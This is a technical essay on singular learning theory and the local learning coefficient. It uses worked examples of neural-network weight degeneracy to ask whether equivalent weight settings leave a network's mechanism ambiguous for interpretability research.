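We can compute the volume directly, with a and b between −1 and 1. The condition a²b² ≤ ε means that |a|·|b| ≤ s, where s = √ε. By symmetry, it is enough to find the area in the quarter where both weights are positive. If a is below s, any b will do, which gives an area of s. If a is larger, b can go up to s/a, and integrating s/a from s to 1 gives s·ln(1/s). The four quarters together have the area

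V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The weights with zero loss form a cross along the two axes. From the origin we can change a alone or b alone without raising the loss, but after a step along one axis the other direction is no longer free. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes such free directions as interacting. Subtracting one dimension for each of them gives too low an effective dimension here. Skalse does this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, explaining that a network's effective dimension falls by two where two one-dimensional valleys cross. In this example it would fall to 0, whereas 2λ = 1.

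Some further losses show how the coefficient, the Hessian and the set of perfect weights can come apart:

| Loss | Weights with zero loss | Rank of Hessian at 0 | λ at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | One point | 2 | 1 |
| a² (b has no effect) | A line | 1 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | A cross | 0 | 1/2 |
| a²b⁴ | A cross | 0 | 1/4 |
| w⁴ (one weight) | One point | 0 | 1/4 |

In the last row, only w = 0 has zero loss, so exact data would determine this weight, yet λ is half of what it would be for w². A low λ can therefore come from a loss that is very flat near a unique minimum, even if no other weights compute the same function. More generally, if the loss along a direction grows as distance to the power β, that direction contributes 1/β to λ. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this rule to measure degeneracy along single directions in a language model. It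 measures the exponent rather than the curvature because the curvature vanishes along the directions of interest.

If K is a product of even powers, K = w₁^(2k₁)·w₂^(2k₂)·…, then λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of factors that attain it. Other losses need a change of coordinates first. For K = a² + b² we can set a = u and b = uv, which gives K = u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never 0, so near the minimum K behaves like u². The change of coordinates also stretches areas by a factor |u|. When the stretching factor is |u|^h, the formula becomes λ = (h + 1)/(2k), which here is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates exist for every real-analytic K. Finding them for a real network is hard, and exact values of λ are known only for a few kinds of model, including networks without activation functions.

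### The coefficient of one trained network

Watanabe's original coefficient describes all the optimal weights at once, and the most degenerate of them determines its value. Lau and colleagues defined a local learning coefficient (LLC) for the particular weights w* that training produces. The LLC is the exponent λ for the part of the volume in a small ball around w*, where w* must have the lowest loss in the ball. To link this exponent to learning, they also assume that w* is at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the ball.

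The local version is needed because weights that compute the same function can differ in how degenerate they are. Let f(x₁, x₂) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and suppose again that the correct output is 0. With independent inputs of mean square 1, the loss is a²(b₁² + b₂²). Here are two settings that compute the zero function:

- At a = 0 and (b₁, b₂) = (1, 0), we can change both input weights slightly and the output remains 0. Only a is constrained, so the LLC is 1/2.
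- At a = 1 and (b₁, b₂) = (0, 0), we can change only a. Both input weights are constrained, so the LLC is 1.

The function therefore determines neither the LLC nor the weights. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues more generally that the weights with zero loss may have to be examined point by point. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, describe the same variation from point to point in ReLU networks. They discuss two local measures of complexity, one of which, the functional dimension, is easy to compute on a finite batch of inputs.

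The LLC varies between members of an equivalence class, but Lau and colleagues prove that it does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. For example, rescaling a ReLU neuron by a factor c multiplies volumes by c·c/c = c, which changes the constant in front of ε^λ but not the exponent. The Hessian does change. With c = 2, the second derivative of the squared error with respect to the input weight falls to a quarter of its value, so Hessian-based measures of a minimum's sharpness can change even when the function stays the same.

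### What the coefficient predicts about learning

Learning theorists care about λ because of its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights and, after n examples, gives each setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL). Weights whose loss is more than a few multiples of 1/n above the minimum then have little probability left. The weights that remain fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) if we ignore the logarithm. Taking logarithms, one finds that the learner favours regions of weight space where

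n·L + λ·log n

is small, where L is the lowest loss in the region. The expression trades accuracy against degeneracy. Suppose that region A has a loss lower by 0.001 per example, while region B has a learning coefficient lower by 10. At n = 10,000, A's advantage is 10 and B's is 10 × ln 10,000 ≈ 92, so the learner prefers B. At a million examples the advantages are 1,000 and 138, and it prefers A. The preference switches at about 117,000 examples. In a regular model, λ log n becomes the familiar penalty of ½ log n per weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) adds that λ/n gives the leading term of the generalisation error in Bayesian learning.

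Practitioners train networks by gradient descent, and whether the same geometry predicts which solutions it selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). Watanabe's theorem also assumes a real-analytic loss, which ReLU networks may not have because ReLU has a corner at zero. The theorem describes the limit of infinite data, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) aims to develop a version for finite samples.

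A low λ also doesn't mean that the function itself is simple. Lau and colleagues, responding to Skalse, construct a model with one weight between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the truth is f₁, the best weight is w = 1. The loss is quadratic there, and λ = 1/2. If the truth is f₂, the best weight is 0, the loss grows as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. In this model the lookup table is the more degenerate solution. Lau and colleagues concede that λ measures complexity relative to a particular model. They suspect that it says more about neural networks, whose weights resemble the source code of an algorithm more than a dial between two given functions, but they leave this as a direction for future work.

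### Behavioural loss and a finite tolerance

For interpretability, we want to know how many ways there are to change a network's weights while it still does the same thing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the ordinary LLC doesn't quite measure this, because of the loss function it uses and the limit in which it is defined.

One problem with the LLC is that different functions can have the same training loss. Suppose that a network cannot fit two labels that are both 0, and outputs 0.1 on the first input and 0 on the second. Another setting of the weights that outputs 0 and 0.1 has the same mean squared error. If a path of equal loss connects the two settings, the LLC counts it as a free direction, even though the outputs change along it. The LLC also requires w* to be a local minimum, but researchers often study networks that have not finished training. If the loss still slopes downwards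 at w*, some neighbouring weights have lower loss, so the volume of nearby weights with loss at most L(w*) + ε does not shrink to zero as ε does.

Bushnaq and colleagues solve both problems by replacing the training loss with a behavioural loss, which measures how far other weights θ depart from the outputs of the trained weights θ*:

L_B(θ) = average over the training inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

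The behavioural loss is 0 at θ* by construction, however poorly the network performs, and it is 0 at other weights only if they give the same outputs as θ* on every training input. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also measures volumes with the KL divergence, so that it can study networks far from a local minimum. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the behavioural loss to find the directions that matter most to a network's behaviour.

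The behavioural LLC can be lower than the LLC of the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues state that it never can be, because zero behavioural loss is the stricter requirement, but there are counterexamples. Take a model whose output is w² on every input, while the correct output is −1. The training loss is (w² + 1)² = 1 + 2w² + w⁴, which is quadratic near its minimum at w = 0, so its LLC is 1/2. The behavioural loss relative to w = 0 is w⁴, with an LLC of 1/4. Both losses are minimised only at w = 0, but the behavioural loss is flatter there. If a network fits its labels exactly, the two losses coincide.

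Their other change is to stop ε from going to zero. A trained network, in their account, implements an algorithm plus some noise, and they give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, which performs better once some of its parts are removed. We might want to treat two networks that differ only in such noise as the same. In the limit of ε → 0, however, even the tiniest effect on the outputs eventually counts as a constraint. They therefore define a learning coefficient at each tolerance,

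λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε),

which is the slope of the graph of log V against log ε.

Their illustration has one weight and the loss L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴, so the behaviour should change when ε is about c⁴:

- If ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates. The loss stays below ε for |w| up to about ε^(1/4), so V ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4.
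- If ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates. Now |w| can go up to about √ε/c, so V ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2.

We can also find the coefficient exactly. If w is the largest weight allowed at tolerance ε, then V = 2w, and differentiating gives λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²). For c = 0.1, where c⁴ = 0.0001, the values are:

| Tolerance ε | Largest allowed w | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.251 |
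| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.262 |
| 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.362 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00995 | 0.495 |

The paper gives the threshold as c^(1/4), which appears to be a misprint. For c = 0.1 that threshold would be 0.56, but the coefficient is still close to 1/4 at ε = 0.01, which is far below it.

Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count of a network at tolerance ε as N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε), where λ_B is the coefficient of the behavioural loss. When every direction is either free or quadratic, this count equals N − N_free. It is 4 for the two-neuron network. They conjecture that a description of the network that captures its behaviour up to ε, without any arbitrary choices of weights, would need N_eff(ε) numbers.

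The proof that the LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates holds only in the limit as ε goes to zero. At a finite tolerance, a change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can alter λ(ε). Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest basing it on the research question. For example, the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starts could set the scale. The choice is also hard in practice. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that, for large language models, there is no guidance on how far the standard LLC estimator may move the weights.

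### Linearly dependent activations

Free directions must come from somewhere in the network's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources, without claiming that the list is complete. They start from the effect of a single weight. Let W_ij be the weight that connects neuron j to neuron i in the next layer, hⱼ the activation of neuron j, and pᵢ the preactivation of neuron i, meaning its input before the activation function. By the chain rule, a small change in W_ij changes the network's output by

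(effect of pᵢ on the output) × hⱼ.

To first order, a small change to a weight changes the network's output by the size of the change times the product of two factors: the activation hⱼ that the weight multiplies and the effect on the output of the preactivation it feeds into. A combination of weight changes has no first-order effect if these products, each multiplied by its weight change, sum to zero on every input in the data. This can happen because the activations hⱼ are linearly dependent or because the effects of the preactivations are linearly dependent.

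Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations h₁, h₂ and h₃, and h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every input in the data. A neuron in the next layer with input weights (2, 2, 0) has the preactivation 2h₁ + 2h₂. The weights (2 + t, 2 + t, −t) give exactly the same preactivation for every t. Each neuron in the next layer can vary its weights this way independently, so if that layer has 128 neurons, one linear dependency creates 128 free directions. A neuron whose activation is constant on the data also creates a dependency, because a bias works like a weight on an activation that is always 1.

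Real activations are rarely exactly dependent, but they may vary very little in some direction. Let s be the root mean square size of the activations along that direction. Changing the corresponding weight by Δ changes the preactivation by about sΔ and the loss by about s²Δ², up to constants, so the loss stays within a tolerance ε if Δ is below √ε/s. With ε = 0.0001 and s = 0.001, the weight can move by about 10, so the direction is effectively free at that tolerance.

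Dependencies between activations can break outside the training data. On a new input with activations (1, 1, 3), where h₃ ≠ h₁ + h₂, the weights (2, 2, 0) give 4 and the weights (1, 1, 1) give 5. The choice of t, which made no difference on the training data, now affects the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay, a common training technique that continually shrinks the weights, favours the equivalent setting with the smallest sum of squares. Here that is (2/3, 2/3, 4/3), with a sum of 2.67 compared with 8 for the original. These weights have no component along the unused direction (1, 1, −1), so the neuron ignores any part of a new activation vector that lies along it. On the new input it gives 5.33, as it would if the activations had been (4/3, 4/3, 8/3), the nearest vector that satisfies the dependency. The settings can still give different outputs on new inputs, but weight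 decay pushes training towards one of them.

### Linearly dependent Jacobians

For each input, a matrix called the Jacobian describes how small changes in a layer's preactivations affect the network's outputs. Suppose the later layers use the preactivations p₁ and p₂ only through their sum. Then we can change the weights to add any multiple of an earlier activation hⱼ to p₁ and subtract it from p₂ without changing the output. Each dependency of this kind gives one degenerate direction in weight space for every neuron in the layer below. Small changes to the input weights of a neuron that never switches on in the data also leave the output unchanged, because its preactivation has no effect.

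These directions are less reliable than those from dependent activations. A Jacobian captures only first-order effects, so the Hessian can be zero along a direction that still changes the network's output. Suppose that p = w·h and the network outputs p². At w = 0, the Jacobian is 0 on every input, but moving w away from 0 changes the output to w²h², and the behavioural loss grows as w⁴. Based on the Hessian, the weight would add nothing to the effective parameter count, but its true contribution is 1/2.

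### Neurons that fire on the same inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU neurons synchronised if they are active on exactly the same inputs in the data. On those inputs both output their preactivations unchanged, and on all others both output 0. The pair therefore behaves like a linear layer that is on or off as a whole, so we can mix the two neurons and undo the mixing in the next layer.

To see the effect, take a network with inputs x and y:

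f(x, y) = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(y).

Suppose that x and y always have the same sign in the data, so that the neurons are synchronised. Multiply the preactivations (x, y) by the matrix C = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]]. The first neuron now computes ReLU(x + 0.5y), and the second still computes ReLU(y). To compensate, multiply the output weights (3, 1) by the inverse of C, which is [[1, −0.5], [0, 1]]. They become (3, −0.5), and the new network is

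g(x, y) = 3·ReLU(x + 0.5y) − 0.5·ReLU(y).

| Input (x, y) | First neuron before | First neuron after | Second neuron | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −2), not in the data | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The two networks' outputs agree on the data, but the first neuron now carries x + 0.5y instead of x. The second neuron carries the same quantity as before, but its output weight has changed sign, so it now lowers the output instead of raising it. Swapping or rescaling neurons cannot turn one network into the other.

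Bushnaq and colleagues require the entries of C to be non-negative, so that mixing two preactivations of the same sign gives another number of that sign and the neurons stay synchronised. If we used −1 in place of 0.5, the first neuron would compute ReLU(x − y), which is 0 at (2, 4). With the compensating output weights (3, 4), the output would be 16 instead of 10.

The matrix C has four entries. Changing the two diagonal entries only rescales the neurons, so synchronisation adds two free directions. In general, a block of s synchronised neurons has s² free directions, including the s rescalings, if their preactivations are linearly independent on the data. If the preactivations are dependent, some of these directions also arise from dependent activations and must be counted only once. If all neurons in a layer are synchronised, the layer is linear on the data and adds nothing to the effective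 parameter count compared with a network that skips it.

Attention heads can be synchronised too. If two heads in a layer have the same attention patterns on all the data, we can mix their values and undo the mixing in their output matrices. For heads of dimension d, this adds 2d² free directions, or 32,768 when d = 128. The condition in the previous section was that the heads have identical products W_Qᵀ W_K, but on a limited dataset it is enough for their attention patterns to match.

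The neurons stop being synchronised when an input outside the data switches on only one of them. At (2, −2) in the table, for example, the original network outputs 6 and the new one 3. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss weight decay only for dependent activations, but we can work out its effect here. The original weights are 1, 1, 3 and 1, and their squares sum to 12. The squares of the new network's weights sum to 11.5, so weight decay slightly favours the mixed version. Among all settings that keep the neurons synchronised and fit the data, the smallest possible sum is 2√10 ≈ 6.3, reached when both neurons compute multiples of 3x + y. The network then outputs ReLU(3x + y), which is 4 at (2, −2). Weight decay therefore narrows the choice of weights, but it leads away from the original neurons for x and y, and it doesn't determine how much each of the two now equivalent neurons contributes to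 the output.

When the neurons feed several outputs, more freedom can remain in the weights. Rotating the pair of preactivations, and rotating the output weights to match, leaves every sum of squares unchanged. A small rotation also keeps the neurons synchronised, provided that neither preactivation is ever very small compared with the other. Weight decay then penalises the rotated networks equally, even though each neuron computes a slightly different mixture of the original preactivations in each network.

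## Whether equivalent weights make one network's mechanism ambiguous

Training gives a network one setting of its weights, but many other settings would compute the same or nearly the same function. There are several arguments that the network therefore has no single mechanism, or that much of what researchers say about its mechanism is arbitrary. These arguments rest on different premises, and the simplest is easy to refute.

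### What behaviour leaves open

Many weight settings compute the same function, and some of them, like the two-neuron and four-neuron networks from the opening section, compute it in different ways. So the function does not determine the mechanism.

This conclusion matters to someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but someone who holds the weights can inspect them directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that such a researcher is better placed than other scientists, because they know every weight, make exact observations, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene anywhere in the network.

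Having the weights doesn't help, however, if claims about the internals are tested only on outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, study steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations at one layer to push its outputs towards a trait such as formality. Adding a steering vector v changes the logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next word, by about Jv, where J is the matrix of the activations' first-order effects on the logits. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect, and no test of the outputs can tell which of them represents formality. This ambiguity is in the vector rather than the network, since anyone with the weights can compute J and see that v₀ has no first-order effect on the logits.

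Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are also weaker evidence for directions with Jv₀ = 0 than they suggest. When they added to v a random unit vector orthogonal to it, the scores from trait classifiers hardly changed. In a separate test they measured the logits, and an added direction as long as v moved them 54% to 84% as far as v did on Llama-3.1-8B and 85% to 105% as far on Qwen2.5-3B. A direction with Jv₀ = 0 would hardly move them. They emphasise that replacing v with a random direction moved the logits further, and on Qwen the shift from adding a direction was 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing v. But a replacement removes one direction and adds another, so this ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 even if all directions had equally large and unrelated effects. The classifiers seem to have missed large changes in the outputs that had little to do with the trait.

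### The invariance argument

A stronger argument applies even to someone who holds the weights:

1. Certain changes to the weights leave the network's function the same.
2. A fact about the mechanism cannot depend on which of the equivalent settings the network happens to have.
3. Therefore, whatever such a change alters is a fact about coordinates and not about the mechanism.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* develops a version of this argument for the last hidden layer of language models. Suppose two models end with hidden states h and h′, each with d coordinates, which they multiply by matrices U and U′ to get their logits. If the logits agree on every input, then U′h′ = Uh. If U′ has rank d, it follows that h′ = Mh, with the same matrix M for every input. M is invertible if U also has rank d and the hidden states span all d dimensions. If the models add biases to their logits, the hidden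 states can also differ by a constant shift.

A property that lies along one coordinate in the first model may therefore extend over many in the second. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* argues that working with a single checkpoint does not remove the problem, because fixing the checkpoint doesn't make its coordinates intrinsic to the information they carry. If a linear formula can read a property off h, another can read it off h′ and give every input the same score. But a claim that three particular coordinates of h are enough to read the property does not carry over to h′, since M can mix them with all the others.

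Premise 2 is more plausible for some changes than for others. Swapping two neurons, for example, changes only their labels, so hardly anyone would call the result a new mechanism.

A change of basis inside an attention head alters more, because it can change the effect of setting one value to 0. In the earlier example, a head stores v₁ + v₂ in place of v₁. Suppose the original values are (3, 2) and the output vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After the change, the values are (5, 2) and the output vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the output is still (3, 2). But if we set the first value to 0, the original head outputs (0, 2) and the new one outputs (−2, 2).

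The two heads have the same mechanism despite this difference, because nothing in a head treats the coordinates of its values separately. To reproduce the original head's (0, 2) in the new head, we set the first coordinate of the new head's value to 2 instead of 0. Every other intervention on one head has a similar match in the other.

The same freedom exists even if we don't change the weights. We can describe the original head equally accurately in terms of v₁ and v₂ or in terms of v₁ + v₂ and v₂. In this case the invariance argument identifies a real ambiguity, which knowing the weights doesn't remove. Both descriptions share the product W_O W_V, which determines what the head reads and writes.

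Splitting a neuron is a harder case. Two identical ReLU neurons with output weights 0.3 and 0.7 can replace one neuron with output weight 1 without changing the network's function. At x = 10, both versions output 10. If we remove a neuron, the single-neuron version outputs 0, while the split version outputs 7 or 3, depending on which copy we remove. That difference would matter to an engineer who prunes neurons, but both versions compute the same single intermediate quantity, ReLU(x). Premise 2 is therefore reasonable when we ask about the algorithm but too strong when we ask how the network responds to damage.

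### Which changes of basis the weights can produce

Premise 1 needs checking too, because a change of coordinates counts only if some setting of the weights produces it. Venkatesh and Kurapath omit this check in an appendix. They take a layer that computes σ(Wh + b) from the activations h below it. For any invertible matrix A, they replace h by Ah, W by WA⁻¹ and the steering vector v by Av. This leaves the layer's output unchanged, with or without steering, because WA⁻¹·A(h + αv) = W(h + αv) for any steering strength α. They conclude that infinitely many pairs of weights and steering vectors produce identical behaviour.

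The proof assumes Ah without showing that the layers below can produce it, and they usually can't if h comes from a layer of ReLU neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and A adds the second activation to the first, the new first activation is ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). This bends along both x = 0 and y = 0, but a single ReLU neuron that reads x and y bends along only one line. Apart from special cases, such as neurons that always fire together on the data, A can only reorder the neurons and rescale their activations by positive factors.

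In transformers, researchers usually steer the activations of the residual stream. The weights can compensate for a change of basis A there only if every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by A and every matrix that reads from it by A⁻¹. Changing one matrix, as in the appendix, is not enough.

RMSNorm narrows the choice of A further. If the network also has separate matrices for reading in and writing out words, A can be a rotation or reflection, possibly with an overall rescaling, but not an arbitrary invertible matrix. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the rotations have 8,386,560 dimensions, about half the 16,777,215 that Venkatesh and Kurapath's formula d² − 1 gives.

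There are still infinitely many equivalent pairs, so their conclusion holds for such models, but restricting A to rotations preserves the angles between vectors. They report cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 for steering vectors that two extraction methods found for the same trait. These numbers would depend on an arbitrary choice of basis if A could be any invertible matrix, but they are the same in every model that a rotation of the stream can produce.

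The appendix also has little bearing on a single network with known weights, as Venkatesh and Kurapath note. Suppose a layer reads only the first of two coordinates, with W = (1, 0), and v = (1, 0). Letting A be a quarter turn gives Av = (0, 1) and WA⁻¹ = (0, 1). Av steers the rewritten network exactly as v steered the original, but it has no effect on the original network.

### The collapse objection

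Premise 2 also needs a limit. A network can check whether a list of ten whole numbers, each between 1 and 10, is a permutation of 1 to 10 by sorting the list and comparing the result with 1, 2, …, 10. It can also look for duplicates, since a list with no duplicates must contain all ten numbers. Suppose that two networks with the same architecture use these two methods and agree on every input. Some change to the weights then turns one network into the other without altering the function. If facts about the mechanism must survive every such change, these networks have the same mechanism, and so do any two networks with the same function. The invariance argument would then prove too much, because it would remove the distinction between mechanism and function.

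One might reply that only gradual changes count, since they seem less likely to replace one algorithm with another. But a wide enough network can hold both algorithms side by side and shift gradually from one to the other. The two-neuron and four-neuron networks show how:

f(x) = (1 − t)·[2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)] + t·[2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)].

This six-neuron network computes the same function for every t. At t = 0 it works like the two-neuron network, and at t = 1 like the four-neuron network, with its cancellation at x = −2. For t between 0 and 1, it combines both mechanisms. A path of equivalent weights therefore doesn't show that the networks at its ends share a mechanism.

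Sun and Toneva prove a formal version of the objection for two models that give the same outputs on a task. In terms of their causal graphs, where a coarser graph can summarise a finer one, the theorem has three parts:

- A single box that turns the input into the output summarises both models.
- Both models summarise a third, which runs them in parallel and averages their outputs, like the six-neuron network at t = 1/2.
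- If each model has a variable that never affects its output, a one-to-one translation exists between the two models.

The claim about a one-to-one translation looks doubtful. The proof packs all the working variables of one model into the idle variable of the other. Changing a working variable can alter the output, but changing an idle variable cannot, so the translation doesn't seem to preserve the effects of interventions. The objection doesn't depend on this claim, though, because the single box already shows that any two models with the same outputs share some description. Sharing a description is therefore too weak a test for having the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva conclude that we can compare interpretations meaningfully only at a fixed level of detail.

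### Which equivalences to discount

We could separate harmless changes from real differences in at least three ways. We could treat only the architecture's weight-space symmetries as harmless. We could follow Sun and Toneva and treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement them. Or we could treat two networks as equivalent if a linear map between their activations matches every intervention on one with an intervention on the other that has the same effect.

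| Pair of networks | Weight-space symmetries only | Same set of implementations | Matching interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons swapped | Same | Same | Same |
| Basis changed in an attention head | Same | Same | Same |
| One neuron split into two | Different | Same, unless the description counts neurons | Same, if the map may merge the copies |
| Sorting and looking for duplicates | Different | Different, unless the description is a single box | Different, unless the map may be nonlinear |

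Discounting only the symmetries is the safest choice, because they hold for all weights and theorems list them for many architectures. But it also makes the finest distinctions, so the split neuron counts as a new mechanism, and so does any change to the input weights of a neuron whose output is unused.

Sun and Toneva define the implementations of an interpretation as all the weight settings of an architecture that the interpretation correctly summarises. They call two interpretations approximately equivalent if the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations is small, meaning that no member of either set lies far from the other set. A description as detailed as the network itself has a single implementation, so every change of weights matters. If the description is a single box and any summary map is allowable, every network that solves the task is an implementation, and the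 definition again fails to distinguish between them. Which weight changes count as a change of mechanism therefore depends on the level of detail someone chooses.

Their test for real networks, called congruity, needs no explicit description of either network. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. Resemblance is measured by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. A score of 1 means that a network's variants resemble it no more closely than the other network does, and a score of 0 means that they always resemble it more closely.

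In the six-neuron network, only the output weights differ between t = 0 and t = 1, so the hidden activations are identical and comparing them directly would show no difference. The comparison therefore needs variants of the network with the idle neurons removed. Four neurons are idle at t = 0 and the other two are idle at t = 1. After the idle ones are removed, the two neurons left at t = 0 are both inactive for negative x, and no linear map can recover from them the activations of the four neurons left at t = 1.

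Sun and Toneva tested the method on the permutation task. They wrote four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting or duplicates, compiled them into transformers, and trained 100 variants of each to keep the same algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting algorithms and the other two.

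Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families, but two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. They made the variants of each model for this comparison by altering attention heads outside the circuits that the earlier studies had found, so the comparison relies on those studies' judgement about which parts matter.

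Matching interventions works well for the split neuron. If the copies have activations a₁ and a₂, the map 0.3a₁ + 0.7a₂ gives the activation of the single neuron, and any intervention on the copies has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the single neuron. But the maps need to be restricted, because Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, any network counts as an implementation of any algorithm for its task if every map is allowed. Allowing only linear maps is reasonable because the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix, which can take any linear combination of them but can't undo an arbitrary encoding.

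Whether two networks count as having the same mechanism can also depend on where we intervene. The synchronised neurons in the previous section gave two networks, 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) and 3·ReLU(x + 0.5y) − 0.5·ReLU(y), that agree whenever x and y have the same sign. If we intervene on their activations, every change to one network has a match in the other, because the output weights undo the mixing exactly. If we instead intervene on the inputs to the ReLUs and give them opposite signs, the outputs can differ, as they did for the input (2, −2). Someone who studies only activations on the data would miss this difference and conclude that the networks have the same mechanism.

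Each of these criteria still requires a choice, but matching interventions with linear maps seems best for a single network with known weights. It disregards details that don't affect the computation, such as the basis of a value vector, and keeps sorting separate from looking for duplicates.

### Explaining the region instead of the point

Another response to degeneracy is to explain the region of weight space a network ends up in, rather than its exact weights. In singular learning theory, a learner favours regions with a good balance of accuracy and degeneracy. On this view, training selects a region of low loss, and which point we get within it is a matter of chance. An explanation should mention only what training selected, so it should leave out whatever varies within the region.

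This is a good argument if we want to know why training produced a network that behaves as it does, provided that the Bayesian picture carries over to gradient descent. The proportion 0.3 to 0.7 between two copies of a neuron can't be part of the explanation, because any other proportion would have worked equally well. A region also suits the fact that explanations are approximate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose a measure of precision. The tolerance ε and the behavioural loss make such a choice explicit. Some tools can be used to study regions directly. The loss kernel, for example, measures how the losses on two inputs vary together as the weights move through a low-loss region.

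The argument fails if we want to know what this network will do with a particular input, because the computer uses one set of weights from the region. For example, when the training data for the two-neuron network lie between 0 and 1, the output weight of its second neuron can vary within the region, yet it affects the output at x = 3. Predicting that output requires the actual weights, not just a description of the region. This matters because unusual inputs are often the reason for looking inside a network.

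A region may also contain several mechanisms. The six-neuron network has perfect accuracy for every t, so any region that includes the whole path includes both ways of computing f and all their mixtures. A single description of that region would have to be vague about the difference between them. The behavioural loss measures distance from the outputs of one trained network, so we still have to pick a point before we can define a region.

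The region of equivalent weights around a network's actual weights is still useful for judging how robust a claim about that network is. In the split-neuron network, the claim that one neuron supplies 30% of the output is true, but small changes to the two output weights can make it false without raising the loss. The claim that the network computes ReLU(x) and passes it on stays true throughout the region.

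### Whether there is one right explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a definite explanation of its own behaviour. They define its "ur-explanation" as the ideal explanation of what it does on a range of inputs, in terms of the internal structures it learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the network's at each layer. For example, the two-neuron formula predicts the four-neuron network's outputs perfectly, but it is not a faithful explanation because it leaves out the cancellation.

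Their argument for uniqueness adapts the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least approximately true. Applied to neural networks, it suggests that a network that predicts new data well has learned something about the real structure of the data. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it would be a miracle if it were far from the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

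The argument supports the idea that there is something definite to find, but not that it is unique. Success is evidence that an explanation is approximately right, and two different explanations can both be approximately right. The attention head is a small counterexample to uniqueness. One explanation uses v₁ and v₂, the other uses v₁ + v₂ and v₂, and each predicts the head's activations exactly. These seem to be the same explanation in two notations, but that makes the explanation unique only up to a change of basis, so we again need a list of harmless changes.

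Experiments on small networks make uniqueness look even less likely, at least under the tests that researchers commonly use. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits and algorithms that passed the same tests in one network. They fixed both the behaviour to explain and the method of simplification, so a difference in the level of detail doesn't account for the result. They count two explanations as incompatible if the two propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The location criterion is strict, since it could count descriptions of one head in two bases as incompatible. In *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, small networks trained on Boolean tasks had significantly more equivalent circuits when their hidden layers were wider. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with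 uniqueness.

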